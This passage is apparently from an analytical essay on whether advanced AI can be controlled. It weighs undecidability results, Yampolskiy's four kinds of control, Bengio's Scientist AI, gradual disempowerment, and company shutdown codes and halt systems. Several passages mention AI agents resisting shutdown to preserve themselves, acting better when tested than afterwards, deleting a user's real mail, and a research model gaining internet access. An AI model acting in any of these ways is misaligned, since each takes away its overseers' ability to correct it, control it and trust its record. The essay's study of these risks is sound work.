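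This refutes the idea that computability theory rules out every safe system. Building one is still not easy, because somebody has to write a judge that recognizes harm, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty. The guarantee can also fail when a program feeds a model's output back to it as the next input, as language-model agents do, because approving each step separately does not check their combined effect.

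Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes part of the mathematics. Alfonseca and colleagues had also relied on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox finds that this theorem cannot in general settle whether a test could show that a machine is contained or moral.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that Melo and colleagues' proposal fails once a system can rewrite itself. People might certify the current system, but no general method can determine whether each such system will still be safe after its next change. A designer could respond by allowing only changes that come with their own proof of safety, but Gumbau Mezquita would count that as giving up some of the system's generality. The theorem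 does not show how much usefulness would be lost with it, which is an engineering question.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argued more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He illustrated four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder.
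- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it has calculated that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

Each kind on the list gives the person more help than the one before and leaves them less to decide. Maes wanted something like the third kind, and Shneiderman feared the fourth. Yampolskiy argues that neither keeping control nor handing it over gives a person both control and safety, because a person who keeps control may give foolish or malicious orders.

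By that standard, people don't control ordinary cars either, since a driver can steer one into a crowd. The argument supports the claim that control doesn't guarantee safety better than it supports the claim that control is impossible. Yampolskiy also restricts his claim to the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and agrees that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He is right that nobody has proved the worst case solvable, but he also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about whether it can be solved.

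These results are little comfort to people who use agents now. A designer could choose a system that engineers can verify, but companies have chosen large language models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from proven parts. The companies rely on tests and outside limits instead of verification.

### Present positions on loss of control

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks companies should stop making agency the goal of AI development. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues warn that current training methods could produce agents with goals nobody intended, including self-preservation, and that people could irreversibly lose control of them. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, stating its uncertainty, but would not pursue goals in the world. It could also act as a guardrail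 by estimating whether another system's proposed action would do harm.

Relying on question-answering systems would apply Shneiderman's preference on a much larger scale, since the software would inform people and people would act. Demand could undermine this approach, because customers pay for agents to do work, and a developer could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next.

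The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, is more cautious. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The report found that the systems of the time lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in some of them, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. Its assessment of what systems can do is already old, because it came out in February, before the breach of the Medicare portal and several new generations of models.

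Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that people will have to restrain a superintelligence. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will change society over decades, because organizations are slow to adapt. They would rely on familiar methods of control, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, and expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

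They also have a good answer to Wiener's bottle factory. They argue that nobody would give a system important decisions until it had proved reliable at smaller ones, and that a system that took orders too literally would fail those earlier tests. Businesses often do work this way. But Summer Yue's agent passed weeks of trials on a small inbox before it deleted mail from her real one. An agent that recognized a test could also behave better during it than afterwards, which would make its record poor evidence of its reliability.

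*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control without any machine rebelling. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to human needs. A government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies would depend less on its citizens' consent. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states that rely on oil revenue.

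No single decision would have to be a mistake. A firm that replaces its managers with cheaper software may be acting sensibly, and a competitor that refuses may go bankrupt. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the effects to reinforce one another, for example when companies use their economic power to influence the rules governments set for them.

Their argument depends on AI replacing people in most of these roles, and on voters failing to protect themselves while they still have influence. Neither is certain. The argument is also hard to test, because each early step would look like ordinary automation.

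Companies have begun to write rules that require models to accept shutdown, and to build equipment for enforcing it. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, from September 2026, Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above completing a task. It makes corrigibility a written instruction by requiring models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version from 2027. Even then, the code will only describe the behavior Microsoft wants, and only tests can show how far training has achieved it.

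OpenAI has built a halt system that, like the emergency packet at Xerox, works independently of the program it stops. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, the central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

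Those 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. A halt system would have helped in the Medicare breach only if OpenAI had noticed the breach much sooner. Wiener's comparison with ataxia fits this well.

### Cause, victims and reversibility

Critics of user agents and theorists of controllability both worried that a person who hands decisions to a system may be unable to correct what follows, but they differed on why. In the 1990s, critics usually blamed an incompetent agent or a badly informed user. An agent might misread a habit or hide what it was doing, or its user might trust it too early. Omohundro and Soares worried about a system that understands its situation well and therefore has a reason to prevent correction.

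The two problems differ in how greater capability affects them. A more capable mail agent would misfile fewer invoices, which would reduce most of Norman's concerns about errors, but a more capable chess robot would be harder to unplug. Wiener's literal machine belongs to both groups, because greater capability may help it understand what its owner meant but also pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Lanier's concern fits neither group, since he thought a good agent would diminish its user as much as a bad one.

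The two debates also differ in who loses control. Maes, Shneiderman and Norman wrote mainly about users, who had chosen the agent and could often choose another. Koster's website owners had not chosen the agents they dealt with, and neither had Services Australia 30 years later. The later debate is usually about people in that position, who could lose control to a system they had never used. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose control together, as workers and citizens, through choices that each made sense to the person making them.

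Critics in the 1960s had not separated these fears. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes the historian Lewis Mumford's warnings that technology was escaping the control of even the elites who managed it, and that people were becoming passive and machine-like. The first fear resembles Bengio's and the second Lanier's. Mumford saw them as one process, because the system no longer needed people who might disobey. Kulveit and colleagues combine the two again, though they emphasize people's lost bargaining power more than their state of mind.

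The early fears and the later debate differ most in whether people could recover. A user who regrets relying on an agent can usually restore the files, change the product or relearn the skill, though some harms, such as a leaked secret, are permanent. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control partly by the lack of a clear way to regain it. A system that resists shutdown would block attempts to regain control, and people whom institutions no longer needed would have little power to demand it back.

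Restricted access, independent logs and a stop control that works from outside are useful against both the early problem and the later one. Maes's plan of letting trust grow with experience is useful mainly against the early problem, because it works by letting people make mistakes and learn from them. It assumes that somebody will still be able to reduce the agent's powers after the worst mistake.
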